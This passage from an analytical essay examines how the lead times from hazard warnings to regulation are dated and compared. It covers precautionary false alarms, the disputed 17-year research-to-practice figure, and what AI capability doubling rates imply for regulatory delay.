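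The count of four false alarms depends on a strict definition. A case counts only if regulators acted and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. The false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Evidence of safety is also hard to obtain. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Of the 64 cases that were real, undecided or false, false alarms would make up 6% (4 cases) if every undecided case proved real and 56% (36 cases) if every one proved false.

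Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with hazards that regulators missed. PreventionWeb goes further and, citing the four cases out of 88, calls precaution "nearly always beneficial". The review can't support either statement because it began with cases that critics had complained about, many of them from a few books. It does show that critics often complained without good reason, but finding out how often precautions are unnecessary would require a representative sample of them. The list also omits recombinant DNA, which would probably qualify as a false alarm, at least for ordinary experiments, because NIH imposed conditions on a hazard that the evidence now suggests was negligible.

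The 1976 flu scare, one of the four false alarms, shows that a short lead time doesn't by itself make a response a success. In January of that year twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. In March most members of a federal advisory committee favoured vaccinating the whole population as soon as possible. President Ford agreed and committed $135 million to vaccines. About 40 million people had been vaccinated before it became clear that the epidemic was not coming, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong at the time. The lead time from the outbreak to the committee's meeting was about two months, shorter than every completed delay in the table except the one for DES, which is listed as zero because seven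 months was rounded down.

One of the older starting dates, 1938 for DES, depends on knowledge that came later. The earliest evidence against DES, from that year, was cancer in laboratory animals, which isn't always a good guide to the risk in people. In 1977 American regulators required a warning label for saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think that the mechanism doesn't operate in people. A reader who had only the animal studies could not have known that they were a good guide for DES and a bad one for saccharin.

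### Seventeen years from what to what?

Medical researchers have had a similar argument about how long research takes to reach patients. The figure people often repeat is an average of 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that had measured such delays. Three of those papers reported 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process.

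Balas and Bohen measured the time from original research to its use in practice by adding up the results of several studies of single stages. One stage took from 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range changed the total to between 17 and 23 years. Grant and colleagues worked backwards through four generations of papers behind advances in the care of newborn babies. The advances took between 13 and 21 years, and three of them took 17. Wratschko timed drugs from discovery to sale. Morris and colleagues' table gives his range as 10 to 17 years, with an average of 12, so his figure of 17 years appears to be the top of a range.

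The other papers used additional start and end dates. Drugs took about six years from the start of clinical testing to an application for approval, and seven and a half years to approval. In one study, the middle half of the delays between the first description of a treatment or technique and its first specific use ran from 0 to 221 years, so an average would mean little. Only one study measured the time until research was used in practice, which is what most people who quote the 17-year figure think it measures.

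The choice of dates also affected estimates of the economic return on research. A study of British research on heart disease estimated the yearly return from better health at 9%, assuming a delay of 17 years. The return would be 13% with a delay of 10 years and 6% with a delay of 25 years. The study found a delay of about 13 years from publication to clinical guidelines, and reached 17 partly by counting from when the research was funded.

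Despite the warning, the number has gained "considerable traction" since the review, according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, which discusses how the wait for a vaccine might shrink from 17 years to 17 months. The two figures differ partly because a count that begins with a new disease leaves out the earlier research on which its vaccine depends. For hazards, too, agreement between several lead times is reassuring only if they measure the same interval. *How long does biomedical research take?* adds that researchers have paid little attention to where in the process the delays occur, which a single total can't show.

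### What two or thirteen years could mean for AI

The choice of dates matters more when the technology changes quickly. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. The number of doublings during a lead time of *L* years is then

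*L × 12 / 4 = 3L*.

A recommendation that governments respond to AI as quickly as they did to CFCs could mean a delay of two years or 13. The length of the tasks would double six times in two years, which multiplies it by 64, and 39 times in 13 years, which multiplies it by about 550 billion.

This arithmetic is not a forecast. Starting from tasks of 16 hours, six doublings would give tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. After 39 doublings, the tasks would take a person more than four billion years of full-time work, so the calculation no longer describes anything real. The rate may also change. At seven months per doubling, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, two years would contain about three doublings and 13 years about 22. Measurement is also near its limit, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values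 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finally, doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete does not double the danger it poses.

The comparison with CFCs is still useful. Their production doubled about every 3.8 years between 1934 and 1974, and even at that pace it would have doubled only between three and four times in 13 years. An AI regulator who acts after the same delay faces a technology that has changed far more since the warning.

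### How to report a lead time

Anyone who publishes a lead time should state both dates, the reason for choosing each, and the range that other reasonable dates would produce. Anyone comparing hazards should also apply one rule to all of them and include open-ended cases as minimums. For AI, a report might give a lead time of 65 years, from Good's 1959 report, the first to describe both the harm and how it could come about, to the EU AI Act of 2024, the first binding law still in force. It would add that other reasonable warning dates give between one and 65 years. It would also say that no reduction had been measured by 2026, so the lead time to a measured reduction is at least 67 years. This is clumsier than "65 years", but it lets a reader who thinks 1959 was too early see how much the lead time depends on that date.

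Historians may object that hazards differ too much for a single rule. CFCs threatened the whole planet, so no national ban could have been enough, but one country could protect its own patients from DES. It is sensible to start the lead time from observed harm for asbestos, but not for human extinction. A rule that ignores such differences will produce precise-looking lead times that are not comparable.

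The objection is right for the history of a single hazard, whose author should choose whichever dates suit the question. It also shows why no single rule should settle a comparison. But tailoring the dates to each hazard makes comparison harder, because readers can't tell how much of the difference between two lead times comes from the hazards and how much from the tailoring. It is better to apply several common rules, chosen before looking up the dates, and to explain beside each figure what is unusual about the case. Where a rule does not fit, the cell should stay empty, as two of the cells for recombinant DNA do. Filling them with the nearest available date would make the table look complete but would bring back the mixing of rules that the table was meant to prevent.
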